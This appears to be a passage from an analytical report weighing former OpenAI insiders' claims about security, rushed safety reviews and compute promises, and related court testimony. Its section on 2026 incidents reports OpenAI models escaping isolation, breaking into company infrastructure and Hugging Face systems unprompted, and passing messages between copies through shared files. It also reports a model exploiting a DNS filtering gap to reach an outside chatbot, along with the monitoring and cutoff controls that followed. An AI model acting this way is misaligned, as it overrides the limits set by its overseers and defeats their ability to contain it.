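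The stolen material was also harder to protect than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that know-how about building AI, unlike weights, cannot be isolated in a single file, because it is spread across source code, documents, messages and people's memories. Someone can pass some of it on in a short conversation. A company could therefore secure its weights and still lose valuable ideas through its chat system. The break-in shows that an outsider got into one part of OpenAI, but it is weak evidence about whether an insider could have copied GPT-4.

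### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

After the break-in, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in a memo to OpenAI's board that the company was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. He joined OpenAI in 2023, so he may have learned about the break-in from colleagues. The memo is not public.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He said the company had accused him of leaking other information, and he argued that the real motive was political. He later said OpenAI's security was not strong enough to protect its key secrets if foreign agents infiltrated the company. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised while working there, and that "this did not lead to his separation". She added that the company disagreed with many of the claims he had since made about its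 work.

Her reply confirms that he raised concerns while he was an employee. Resentment over losing his job therefore cannot explain the memo, though it might have affected what he said afterwards. OpenAI did not say which of his later claims it disputed.

Why OpenAI dismissed him is a separate question, and outsiders can't answer it. He may have written an accurate memo and still broken the rules on confidential information. OpenAI may also have enforced those rules more strictly because he had annoyed its managers. The dismissal letter and records of how OpenAI treated others who had shared similar material would help settle this. But even proof that OpenAI punished him for the memo would not show that its security was weak, since managers can resent a mistaken complaint as much as a correct one.

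A similar dispute arose in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company cited a "breach of trust" and that the three had accused it of putting corporate interests before safety. OpenAI said they had broken its rules for handling sensitive information. The researchers replied that working with outside safety groups was part of their jobs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). The similarity between the two disputes suggests that OpenAI's secrecy rules often conflict with its safety researchers' understanding of their duties, but it doesn't show who was right in 2024.

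### How far the three accounts support one another

The testimony, the break-in and the memo concern different attackers and partly different targets, so they are not three confirmations of the same weakness in OpenAI's security.

| Evidence | Possible thief | What was at risk | Best support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders's testimony | Employees | Model weights | His oath |
| The 2023 break-in | An outside hacker | Design details in staff discussions | Two anonymous sources and an announcement to all staff |
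| Aschenbrenner's memo | Foreign governments | The company's secrets in general | OpenAI's confirmation that he raised concerns |

If Saunders's claim was right, Aschenbrenner's probably was too. A foreign intelligence service can recruit or blackmail an employee, so a company that hundreds of its own staff could steal from would have little chance of stopping it. But Aschenbrenner could be right even if Saunders was wrong, because few companies of any kind could withstand a determined state, even with good defences against their own researchers.

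The two men had also worked on the same team, so they may have discussed security and picked up some of the same opinions. The break-in is independent of both men, but it supports Saunders's claim only slightly. A company that neglects one kind of security is somewhat more likely to neglect another, but hackers have accessed messages at many firms that carefully guarded their most valuable files. None of the three is another observation of the flaw that Saunders described.

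### Tighter rules in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI never accepted that it had neglected security. Matt Knight, then its head of security, told the Times in 2024 that the company had started investing in security "years before ChatGPT". By then OpenAI had also appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, to its board and its Safety and Security Committee.

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had made its security much stricter. The company had limited which employees could see sensitive algorithms and new products, and kept some of its technology on computers with no outside connection. Staff needed a fingerprint scan to enter certain rooms, and internal systems could not connect to the internet without explicit approval. The newspaper linked the changes to fear of foreign spying and said they had sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek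 released a rival model that January.

These are the kinds of measures Saunders would have wanted, and the new limits imply that more employees could see sensitive work before. But they do not show that employees could get around the old limits. DeepSeek's success also gave OpenAI a new reason to worry about copying, whether or not its earlier controls had worked.

The company also tied its protections to what its models could do. Under its current *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with High capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. For a model rated Critical, the highest level, it must have safeguards in place during development. In *OpenAI*, a report for Bloomberg, Coulton (2025) wrote that by December 2025 the company was planning as though each new model might pose a high risk and intended to bring in outside security experts as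 advisers.

### The incidents of 2026

The most serious known failure was caused by OpenAI's own models, not by an employee. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills with some safeguards reduced when they got past the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face.

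The weak point was an internal service that OpenAI used to fetch software components. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article based on the company's documents, copies of the model that should have had no contact with one another left messages in files on the service and also used it to reach the internet. The service became unstable and stopped working on 4 July, and staff began treating the problem as a security incident the next day. OpenAI later called the episode a "warning shot".

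In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) listed the repairs. The company was removing shared services that might be vulnerable, reducing standing privileges (permissions an account always has instead of requesting when needed), and improving its ability to collect and monitor security logs. OpenAI admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. It had also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks.

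The new controls did not fully work. On 20 September, a research model was practising web searches on a stored copy of the internet. It found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. "The incident exposed a gap in our controls over network restrictions", OpenAI wrote in a report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

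OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. 日本時事新聞 reported that it took two and a half hours to stop the run. In August the company had written that it expected its teams to pause the activity after a top-priority alert unless they could rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If this alert had that priority, the staff missed a deadline the company had published about a month earlier. Detection worked well, but the human response seems to have been slower.

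OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's own report attributes the pause to the gap in its network controls, but the press did not always make the cause clear. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) covered the announcement alongside a separate disclosure, made the same day, about agents that had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites.

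Training then resumed without access to the live internet, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the new system in November. The company had added two independent barriers, and it now has its strongest models continually try to break out so that staff can find weaknesses first. A central control can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Once a model leaves the research environment for use by staff, however, it can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal Slack messages. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and watches these models closely for attempts to send data outside.

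OpenAI has also changed its disclosure policy. It now says it will investigate any failure of its safeguards, even one that did no harm, and make it public where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication. Under this policy, an employee could at least have asked the company to reveal the 2023 break-in, which stayed secret for more than a year.

### Does later tightening confirm earlier weakness?

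OpenAI says it tightened its security because its models had become more capable, and there is good evidence for that. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, rated a model called Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first model to reach that level. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Anyone who stole it could use it for skilled hacking around the clock, so it needs much stronger protection than GPT-4 did.

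OpenAI's tightening of its security controls is weak evidence about how good they were in 2023, because more dangerous models and bolder spies gave even a company with sound controls reason to tighten them. Suppose a company with weak controls in 2023 had a 95 percent chance of tightening them by 2026, and a company with sound controls had an 85 percent chance. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.1, so an outsider who thought there was a 63 percent chance that Saunders was right would move to 66 percent.

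Admissions about particular flaws are much stronger evidence, but only for the period they cover. OpenAI has admitted that its network controls had a gap in September 2026, so outsiders can accept this without a witness's testimony. The company has made no comparable admission about access to GPT-4. If the engineers who reduced standing privileges in 2026 found accounts that had been able to access model weights since 2023, their notes would strongly support his testimony. The published account omits how old those permissions were and what they gave access to.

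### What testimony about 2024 says about OpenAI now

Saunders last saw OpenAI's systems in February 2024, and the company has since rebuilt many of them. His claim about access controls is therefore poor evidence that an ordinary employee could steal a model today. A recent penetration test would be better evidence of whether one could.

His account of why security was weak may have held up better. He told the senators that the company was reluctant to adopt measures that slowed its researchers down. OpenAI has since confirmed that security measures can do this, writing in August 2026 that the new requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring alone used about 20 percent as much computing power as what it monitored. The company adopted the requirements anyway, which counts against the idea that it will always choose speed, but it adopted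 many of them only after its models had broken into another company.

Saunders also doubted that OpenAI would be ready in time for much more powerful systems. The failures of July and September 2026 lend some support to that doubt, and he had warned the senators about cyberattacks by AI systems as well as the theft of models. OpenAI found the September gap with its own monitoring and stopped work to repair it, which is better than he might have expected. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, OpenAI argued that developers should have to document their safeguards before continuing any major run of this kind of training. If OpenAI keeps such documents, similar claims by engineers who leave in the future will be easier to check.

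## Claims that safety reviews were skipped, rushed or under-resourced

No public record yet confirms or refutes what Saunders said about access controls. Four complaints about safety reviews and resources are easier to check because each concerns a named model or a published promise. In the table, "confirmed" means that the company responsible, or someone speaking for it, has admitted the claim's central fact.

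| Claim | Who made it | Company's response | Latest record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the Deployment Safety Board approved it | Kokotajlo, who had heard it from others | Microsoft denied it | Microsoft admitted it in June 2024 | Confirmed |
| Altman wrongly told Murati that lawyers had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from the board's review | Murati, who heard him say it | OpenAI's head lawyer gave her a different account | Her sworn deposition, shown in court in 2026 | Partly confirmed |
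| OpenAI squeezed its GPT-4o safety tests into one week | Three anonymous insiders | OpenAI denied cutting corners | A representative of the testing team agreed that it took a week | Confirmed, but whether a week was enough is open |
| The Superalignment team never got the computing power OpenAI had promised | Leike in general terms, and later press reports | OpenAI said the promise covered safety work across the company | A reported share of 1 to 2 percent | Open |

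### Microsoft's test in India

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Between those dates, Microsoft tested a new version of Bing on users in India, and some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4. Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022, told the New York Times about the test in June 2024. He had heard from others that Microsoft started it without the Deployment Safety Board's approval (Roose, 2024). His claim is therefore secondhand, though he was well placed to hear about the test.

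Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied the story, saying that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He added that Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it. The NZ Herald reprinted an early version of the article, which contains the denial but nothing further on the dispute.

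Microsoft then looked into the matter again and changed its answer. In a second statement, Shaw said that Bing had run "a small flight", meaning a trial on a limited number of users, which "mixed in results from an early version" of the model that became GPT-4. He said the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, but that the tests received approval later.

Press accounts disagree about when Microsoft reversed its denial. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) places the reversal after an investigation that The New Yorker published in April 2026, which is almost two years too late. According to the updated New York Times article, Microsoft changed its position after the article first came out on 4 June 2024. A blog reposted the updated text that same month, so the reversal came within four weeks of the denial.

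The denial may have been an honest mistake. When the Bing chatbot became notorious for its strange conversations in February 2023, a Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using "earlier models". If most of that testing did use older models, the spokesman who issued the denial could easily have missed a small trial that added GPT-4. But he flatly denied a test that his own company had run. A quick corporate denial is therefore weak evidence, even when outsiders have no reason to think the spokesman is lying.

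Users had complained publicly about the chatbot long before Kokotajlo spoke. Fortune (2023) reported that people in India seemed to have encountered the erratic chatbot months before it alarmed Americans, and Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* dated the first signs of trouble to November 2022. These complaints show that Microsoft was testing a badly behaved chatbot on the public, but not which model wrote a particular answer. Confirming that key point required Microsoft's own records.

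Kokotajlo also said that the board learned of the tests through reports that Bing was acting strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely. That part of his account remains unsettled. Roose wrote that Microsoft had confirmed Kokotajlo's allegations, but Shaw's statements, as Roose reported them, cover only the model and the missing review. Jacob Hilton, another signatory of the right-to-warn letter, has since said the incident was "kind of completely ignored", according to Madhyamam. But he and Kokotajlo campaigned together, and the board's minutes would be better evidence than either man's memory.

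### OpenAI's part in the India test

Microsoft ran the trial, reportedly against OpenAI's advice. Madhyamam took this account from The New Yorker's investigation, which drew on interviews and internal documents. If the account is correct, the missed review is mainly evidence about Microsoft. It would also show a weakness in the joint board, which could not do its job if one partner could start a public test without asking.

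This advice is separate from a later warning about the main Bing launch in February 2023. Warren, in *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing’s bizarre AI responses*, reported that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to add GPT-4 to Bing slowly because the chatbot might give inaccurate and unpredictable answers. That warning makes it more believable that OpenAI also had doubts about the smaller trial a few months earlier, but it does not confirm that anyone expressed them.

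Altman's role is harder to establish. Madhyamam reports that McCauley learned of the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. It also says that Microsoft had not told OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time, so Altman may not have known about it at that meeting. If he did, he did not tell the directors responsible for overseeing him about a breach of a safety agreement.

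The Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey covered the same events in a book, and her newspaper published an excerpt in the spring of 2025. Two summaries of the excerpt differ on Altman's role. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, he failed to tell the board that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 without approval. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger Zvi, who thinks Altman deserved to be fired, wrote that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test. Allowing a test is more serious than failing to report one, and it does not fit well with the report that OpenAI advised against the test. A dated message telling Altman about the test would show which version is closer to the truth.

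A related charge in Hagey's excerpt does not depend on Microsoft's conduct. According to the excerpt, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later found that it had approved only one. This may be part of what she had in mind when she mentioned the Deployment Safety Board to Senator Hawley without elaborating. The dispute should be one of the simplest to resolve, because it depends only on whether the joint board had approved the other two enhancements before Altman spoke.

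Campbell testified in 2026 that the model Microsoft tested in India posed little danger itself. She was a critic of OpenAI and Musk's lawyers had called her, so she had no obvious reason to play the danger down. GPT-4's later general release caused no catastrophe, which also suggests the danger was small. Microsoft has admitted a breach of procedure, but nobody has shown that it exposed people in India to anything worse than a rude and unreliable chatbot.

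### GPT-4 Turbo and the lawyer's answer

In November 2023, eleven days before the board fired Altman, OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4. The dispute about its review is over whether the model needed the joint board's approval, what Altman told Murati about that, and whether the joint board reviewed it in the end.

Murati answered the second question under oath. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reported that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she replied "no" (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026).

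AI Directory reports that she checked with Jason Kwon, whose account did not match Altman's, so she was not relying on a feeling that Altman was lying. According to Zvi's summary of Hagey's excerpt, the head lawyer denied exempting GPT-4 Turbo. A court could treat Kwon's answer as OpenAI's own statement. His answer is also better evidence than a typical remark by a colleague, because he had no obvious reason to contradict his chief executive.

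This is good evidence that Altman's statement was false, but weaker evidence that he lied. Murati could say what she heard and what Kwon told her, but she was asked about her own understanding. Altman might have misread a vague answer from a lawyer, or confused GPT-4 Turbo with a smaller change that needed no review. Any messages between Altman and Kwon on the subject would help.

Several other people have repeated the story, which makes it look better supported than it is. Sutskever included it in a long file of complaints about Altman, and Zvi notes that screenshots from Murati's Slack account supported much of that file. McCauley testified that Sutskever gave her dozens of pages of examples. The story may therefore have passed from Murati to Sutskever to McCauley, in which case Murati is the only source for all three accounts. A screenshot of Kwon's reply would add more than Sutskever's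 and McCauley's accounts together, because he would have written it before anyone was preparing a lawsuit.

The story has also changed as it spread. Sarkari Forms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a repost of a Business Insider article, says McCauley testified that Altman made his false statement about GPT-4 Turbo before the model's "launch in India". Microsoft's unreviewed trial in India took place about a year earlier and used an early version of GPT-4. Either McCauley or the reporter seems to have combined the two incidents. Someone who read only this version would wrongly conclude that Altman had invented legal advice to get the India test past the board.

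Steven Molo, a lawyer for Musk, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, the Piedmont Exedra reported. Molo put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying as an expert on nonprofits. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. But he was giving an opinion on facts that Molo had asked him to assume, so the exchange is not evidence that the review was skipped.

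Murati's account contradicts the assumption that the review was skipped. According to AI Directory, she made sure that the model went through the joint board anyway. If so, the review went ahead despite Altman's false statement because a senior executive checked his claim and acted on what she found. That outcome is reassuring, but it is uncomfortable that the review depended on Murati being suspicious enough to ask.

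It is still unclear whether GPT-4 Turbo needed the joint board's approval. Under the procedure Microsoft described, a model goes to the board only if it crosses an agreed capability threshold, and a cheaper version of an approved model might not cross one. Even Zvi, who considers the false statement a serious offence, thought that a decision not to send this model to the board would have been "not crazy". Murati described her criticism of Altman as entirely about management, which seems right on this point. Her testimony is much stronger evidence that Altman was not candid than that OpenAI released an untested model.

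### One week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o, launched on 13 May 2024, was the first major model OpenAI tested under its Preparedness Framework. Three people familiar with the work told The Washington Post that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the new tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. The evaluators fitted the tests into a single week, although employees complained. Before testing began, OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party. One of the three said the company had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch", and added, "We basically failed at the process".

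OpenAI's spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A representative of the preparedness team, which runs these tests, confirmed to the newspaper that the evaluations had taken one week and that the timing had been "squeezed", but maintained that a week was enough to finish them. He said the team was rethinking its approach and that its members had told one another not to do it that way again.

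The length of the testing is therefore no longer in dispute. The representative spoke anonymously, as did the three critics, but his admission that the schedule was tight is stronger evidence than their claims because he was defending the company. He and the critics still disagree about whether the schedule allowed adequate testing.

The representative also described preparations that make the week look less reckless. In April he had told Murati and other leaders that time would be short. They agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The team rehearsed for a few weeks before the launch and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to start as soon as the final model was ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would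 be little time to study the results.

With that fallback, OpenAI expected to have something safe to launch either way, so planning a party before the results were in was less careless than it sounds. But the plan would have worked only if the evaluators could recognise a problem within days and executives were then willing to replace the model they had been about to announce. The short time for the Safety Advisory Group is arguably more worrying than the short time for the tests. The group was meant to give a second opinion on the evaluators' work, and if it must answer at once, it will find it hard to do more than accept the scores.

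OpenAI published its system card for GPT-4o, a public safety report, in August 2024, almost three months after customers began using the model. The company rated the model as medium risk overall, because of how persuasive its writing could be, and as low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and acting autonomously. A medium rating was a pass, which the employees who complained about the schedule had expected, so the ratings do not contradict them. Rushed testing could have produced the same ratings as slower testing, particularly for a model that was not very dangerous.

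The single week in the complaint covered only the catastrophic-risk evaluations of GPT-4o, not all the safety work. OpenAI wrote in the card that more than 100 outside testers had worked on versions of the model between early March and late June 2024. Some of that testing took place after the launch, which fits Held's statement that the company did not release some multimedia features at first so that it could continue its safety work.

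Other former insiders add little on this point. On a podcast, Saunders described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date, but he had left three months before GPT-4o came out, so he must have meant earlier products. Leike was still at OpenAI during the testing and resigned a few days after the launch, but he did not name the model in his complaint about shiny products. Toner told the Senate about the GPT-4o launch, but she was relying on what she had read. The best evidence remains the accounts of the three anonymous insiders and the company's representative.

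### Testing times in 2025

Held told The Washington Post that OpenAI had committed to giving the tests more time in future. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had instead cut testing time. According to City AM's summary of the story, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, evaluators now had days to test a new model, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester called the new schedule reckless and said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". Some researchers at the company also thought it was no longer rigorously testing whether its models could help people make biological weapons.

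If the Financial Times was right, OpenAI broke its commitment in less than a year. This charge is more serious than the one about GPT-4o because it describes a normal schedule rather than a one-time lapse. The current tester had first-hand knowledge. Kokotajlo also criticised the company in the coverage, saying no law obliged AI developers to tell the public what their models could do. But he had left a year earlier and could not have seen the new timetable.

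OpenAI insisted that safety was still a priority and pointed to automated tools and the testing of "near final" versions. Both could shorten the testing period without reducing the amount of testing. Automated tools can run thousands of test questions overnight that would take human evaluators weeks. If the company tests a nearly finished version thoroughly, it may need only a few days to check whether the last changes made any difference. But a short final check might miss a new ability added by the last round of training.

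The number of days is therefore a poor measure of how well OpenAI tested its models. A list of the tests it ran on each version, with the hours spent and the results, would be much more informative. It would also help readers assess the claim about biological weapons, the part of the Financial Times story that shorter schedules cannot prove or disprove.

The six-month figure for GPT-4 fits the dates, since the model was released about seven months after its training ended. But during that period, while safety testing was still under way, members of the public were using an early version in Microsoft's unreviewed trial in India. This complicates the comparison for OpenAI's critics, who often treat GPT-4 as the example of a patient launch.

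### The release process in late 2026

By late 2026, OpenAI had more formal steps before releasing a model than it had for GPT-4o, including the foundation committee's power to halt a release. Altman, or someone acting for him, still makes the first decision about a release.

The company has also started writing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. Jasmine Wang, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, helped run that work. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed an open letter to the three bodies they described as responsible for overseeing safety there: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council. They did not include the joint board with Microsoft, but they may have been writing only to OpenAI's own bodies,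 so the omission does not show that the joint board has stopped working.

Safety cases could address the complaint about GPT-4o better than a minimum number of testing days would. Reviewers could check whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and a rushed team would have to show where it had cut its tests. But reviewers would need time to read the argument and object to it. The chief executive had agreed to tight schedules before, and safety cases do not remove his reasons for wanting to launch.

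Korbak and colleagues also warned that their dismissal had left former coworkers afraid to speak and unsure what contact with outside experts was still allowed. They have an interest in presenting the dismissal as harmful, and OpenAI accuses them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. If they are right about the fear, however, fewer people would complain about a rushed safety review now than in 2024, so a lack of complaints would not show that schedules had improved.

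### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. It gave the team four years to solve the problem of controlling AI smarter than people, and promised to dedicate 20 percent of "the compute we've secured to date" to the effort. Many later accounts describe this as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, which is a larger promise. The company's supply of compute was growing fast, so a fifth of what it had secured by July 2023 would soon be much less than a fifth of what it was using.

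The announcement also left open how fast the team could use its share. Suppose, for example, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023.

| Reading of the promise | Team's share if OpenAI uses 200 units in the next year | Team's share if it uses 400 units |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of everything the company uses | 40 units, or 20% | 80 units, or 20% |
| A fifth of the July 2023 amount, every year | 20 units, or 10% | 20 units, or 5% |
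| A fifth of the July 2023 amount, once, spread evenly over four years | 5 units, or 2.5% | 5 units, or 1.25% |

The Superalignment team seems to have received less than most of these readings imply. Tech Brew summarised The New Yorker's finding that it got only about 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware. That would break the promise under the first two readings in the table. Under the third, it would be enough if OpenAI's total use had quadrupled, though few readers of the announcement can have expected so small a share. Old chips also do less computing per hour than new ones, so a percentage of chips would overstate what the team could do with them.

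Leike's complaint that his team had been "struggling for compute" supports the general account, but he didn't say how much compute it had, and a team with a generous allowance can still struggle if its experiments are large enough. Saunders also told the senators about a struggle for resources but gave no number. If the unnamed sources behind the 1 to 2 percent figure belonged to the same team, they may all have relied on the same internal estimate.

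In July 2024, after the Superalignment team had closed, OpenAI told senators that it had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the company, not one team. Altman repeated this on X shortly afterwards. Neither disputed that the team had received much less than a fifth, but on their reading, whether OpenAI kept the commitment depends on how much all of its safety work received.

The original announcement partly supports that answer, because OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute to solving the problem. But OpenAI also described the new team's work as an addition to its existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safer. Readers in 2023 had good reason to think those efforts did not count towards the 20 percent, so on the wording alone, the former employees have the better case.

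The target is also much easier to meet under the wider definition. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If monitoring counts, the company could come close to its target while devoting almost no computing power to the research that the Superalignment team was set up to do. Monitoring may well be a better use of the computing power, but it is not what OpenAI announced.

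The claim that OpenAI broke its promise therefore remains unsettled, even though the team probably received a small share. To settle it, the company would have to publish three figures: how much computing power it had secured by 5 July 2023, how much the team used before it closed, and how much has gone to the same research since then. OpenAI reads the four years as running until July 2027, so it could argue that it still has time to provide the rest.

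### Why some claims could be checked

Kokotajlo's claim about Microsoft's test has the strongest confirmation, although it began as hearsay. It is the only one of these claims that a company has fully admitted, even though Leike had firsthand knowledge for his, having run the team whose computing power was in question. Kokotajlo had named a company, a country, a product and a year, so anyone with access to Bing's records could check his claim.

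It also helped that OpenAI did not control those records. Microsoft had its own reputation to protect, and a false denial would have embarrassed it if someone at OpenAI had produced the evidence. By contrast, only OpenAI knows how it divided its computing power between teams, so no other company can be asked about it. Future insiders could make their claims more credible by naming the other organisations involved, such as a cloud provider or an outside testing firm.

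Murati's claim had a similar advantage on a smaller scale, because she could name Kwon as the lawyer whose advice Altman had cited. Without him, it would be her word against Altman's about a private conversation. The representative did not deny the complaint about GPT-4o, and a denial would have been risky because the complaint concerned a widely known launch date and a week that many people had in their calendars.

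Press attention also helped draw out these responses. Microsoft checked its records properly only after the New York Times had printed its first answer, and the preparedness team's representative gave his account when a newspaper was about to publish his critics' version. This suggests that other claims from 2024 may remain unconfirmed because no reporter has put them to the right company, rather than because they are false.

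### From a missed step to neglect

Kokotajlo saw the India test as an example of a wider pattern in which safety procedures existed but rarely slowed anything down. Microsoft's admission confirms only that one example, because even a careful company will sometimes miss a step, and former insiders have no reason to tell reporters about reviews that went smoothly.

How much one missed review should change an outsider's view of a company depends on how many reviews were due. Suppose that a careful company misses 2 percent of its reviews, a careless one misses 20 percent, and the outsider initially sees a 30 percent chance that the company is careless.

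| What the outsider learns | Probability if the company is careful | Probability if it is careless | Chance that the company is careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| It missed at least one of ten reviews | 18% | 89% | 68% |
| It missed exactly one of three | 6% | 38% | 74% |
| It missed exactly one of fifty | 37% | 0.02% | 0.02% |

The figures are invented, but the rows differ enough to matter under most assumptions. One missed review in three would be worrying, while one in fifty would be a very good record. Nobody outside the two companies knows how many models and further deployments the joint board has considered since 2021. The India test is therefore solid evidence that the procedure failed once, but only moderate evidence that it failed often.

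GPT-4 and GPT-4o turned out not to be very dangerous, and their testers had not expected them to be, but this does not show that OpenAI's reviews were adequate. A company reviews its models because its expectations may be wrong, and it must decide how seriously to take each review before it knows whether the model is harmful. A team that has got used to finishing reviews in a week, or to learning about a trial after it has started, may do the same with a model that deserves more time.

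Neglect is also a claim about priorities, so people can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether OpenAI was neglectful. For GPT-4o, OpenAI paid for evaluators in several cities and prepared a fallback, but it let the launch date determine how long the tests could take. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe was tiny could call that a sensible compromise, while someone who fears that each new model might be the first dangerous one could call it neglect. The joint board's log would narrow the disagreement, especially if it recorded how often reviews had delayed launches. A long series of reviews that never delayed a launch would support Kokotajlo's complaint better than the India test does.

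## Testimony and cross-examination in Musk v. OpenAI

Five of the nine main witnesses testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, where the company's lawyers could question them and each side could force the other to hand over documents. Saunders and Toner had also testified under oath before the Senate, but nobody at that hearing was trying to find weaknesses in their testimony.

Musk alleged that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had turned a charity he helped fund into a business that enriched its insiders. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay $150 billion to OpenAI's charitable arm. He also owns a competitor, xAI, which is now part of his rocket company SpaceX, so he stood to gain if OpenAI was held back. OpenAI (2025) told the court that Musk had quit because the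 other founders would not give him control or let his car company, Tesla, absorb OpenAI.

Musk's motives don't change what Murati heard Altman say. But Musk's lawyers chose which former insiders to call, and they had no reason to look for people who were happy with the company.

### What a lawsuit can force into the open

In January 2026 the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence, including parts of the depositions of Altman, Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) published long extracts.

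These papers sometimes contained information that a witness would not give. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he still owned part of OpenAI, but on his lawyer's instructions he refused to say how much. A text message from November 2023, when Microsoft was discussing whether to hire OpenAI's staff, provides a good estimate. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, wrote that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion without Sutskever's vested shares or $29 billion with them, so his stake was worth about $4 billion at the time.

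However, lawyers generally receive only the documents they request. Sutskever had written a second memo, about Brockman, and Musk's lawyer Steven Molo complained during the deposition that he had never received it. Sutskever's lawyer replied that Molo's team had known about the memo but had not requested it. OpenAI's lawyer also objected that Musk's side had highlighted passages in the exhibits it showed the witness.

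Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to a jury partly because it depended on "whether a jury believes the people who will testify". But safety was a side issue, since nobody had to prove that OpenAI's models were unsafe. Ortutay and O'Brien reported in *Musk v. Altman live updates* that the judge had warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI. The lawyers had little reason to ask about stolen model weights or the week allowed for testing GPT-4o.

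### The former employees' brief

A year before the trial, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the court to accept their amicus brief, a filing in which outsiders offer a judge information or arguments. Lawrence Lessig, the legal scholar who had represented the right-to-warn group, made the request for them on 11 April 2025, according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025). OpenAI was then planning a restructuring that might have ended the nonprofit's control. The former employees argued that giving up this control "would fundamentally violate its mission", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025).

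*Ex-OpenAI Staffers Oppose For-Profit Transition* lists the brief's twelve signatories, including Campbell, Saunders and Kokotajlo. Four of them (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Wainwright) had also signed the right-to-warn letter by name, so the brief is partly a second statement from the same people.

The judge refused to accept it, noting that it contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions she then had to decide. She did not find the assertions false. Courts normally hear facts from witnesses whom the other side can question, and the twelve were offering theirs in a document. Campbell later testified, and OpenAI's lawyers could fairly treat her as someone who had already taken a position on the company's future.

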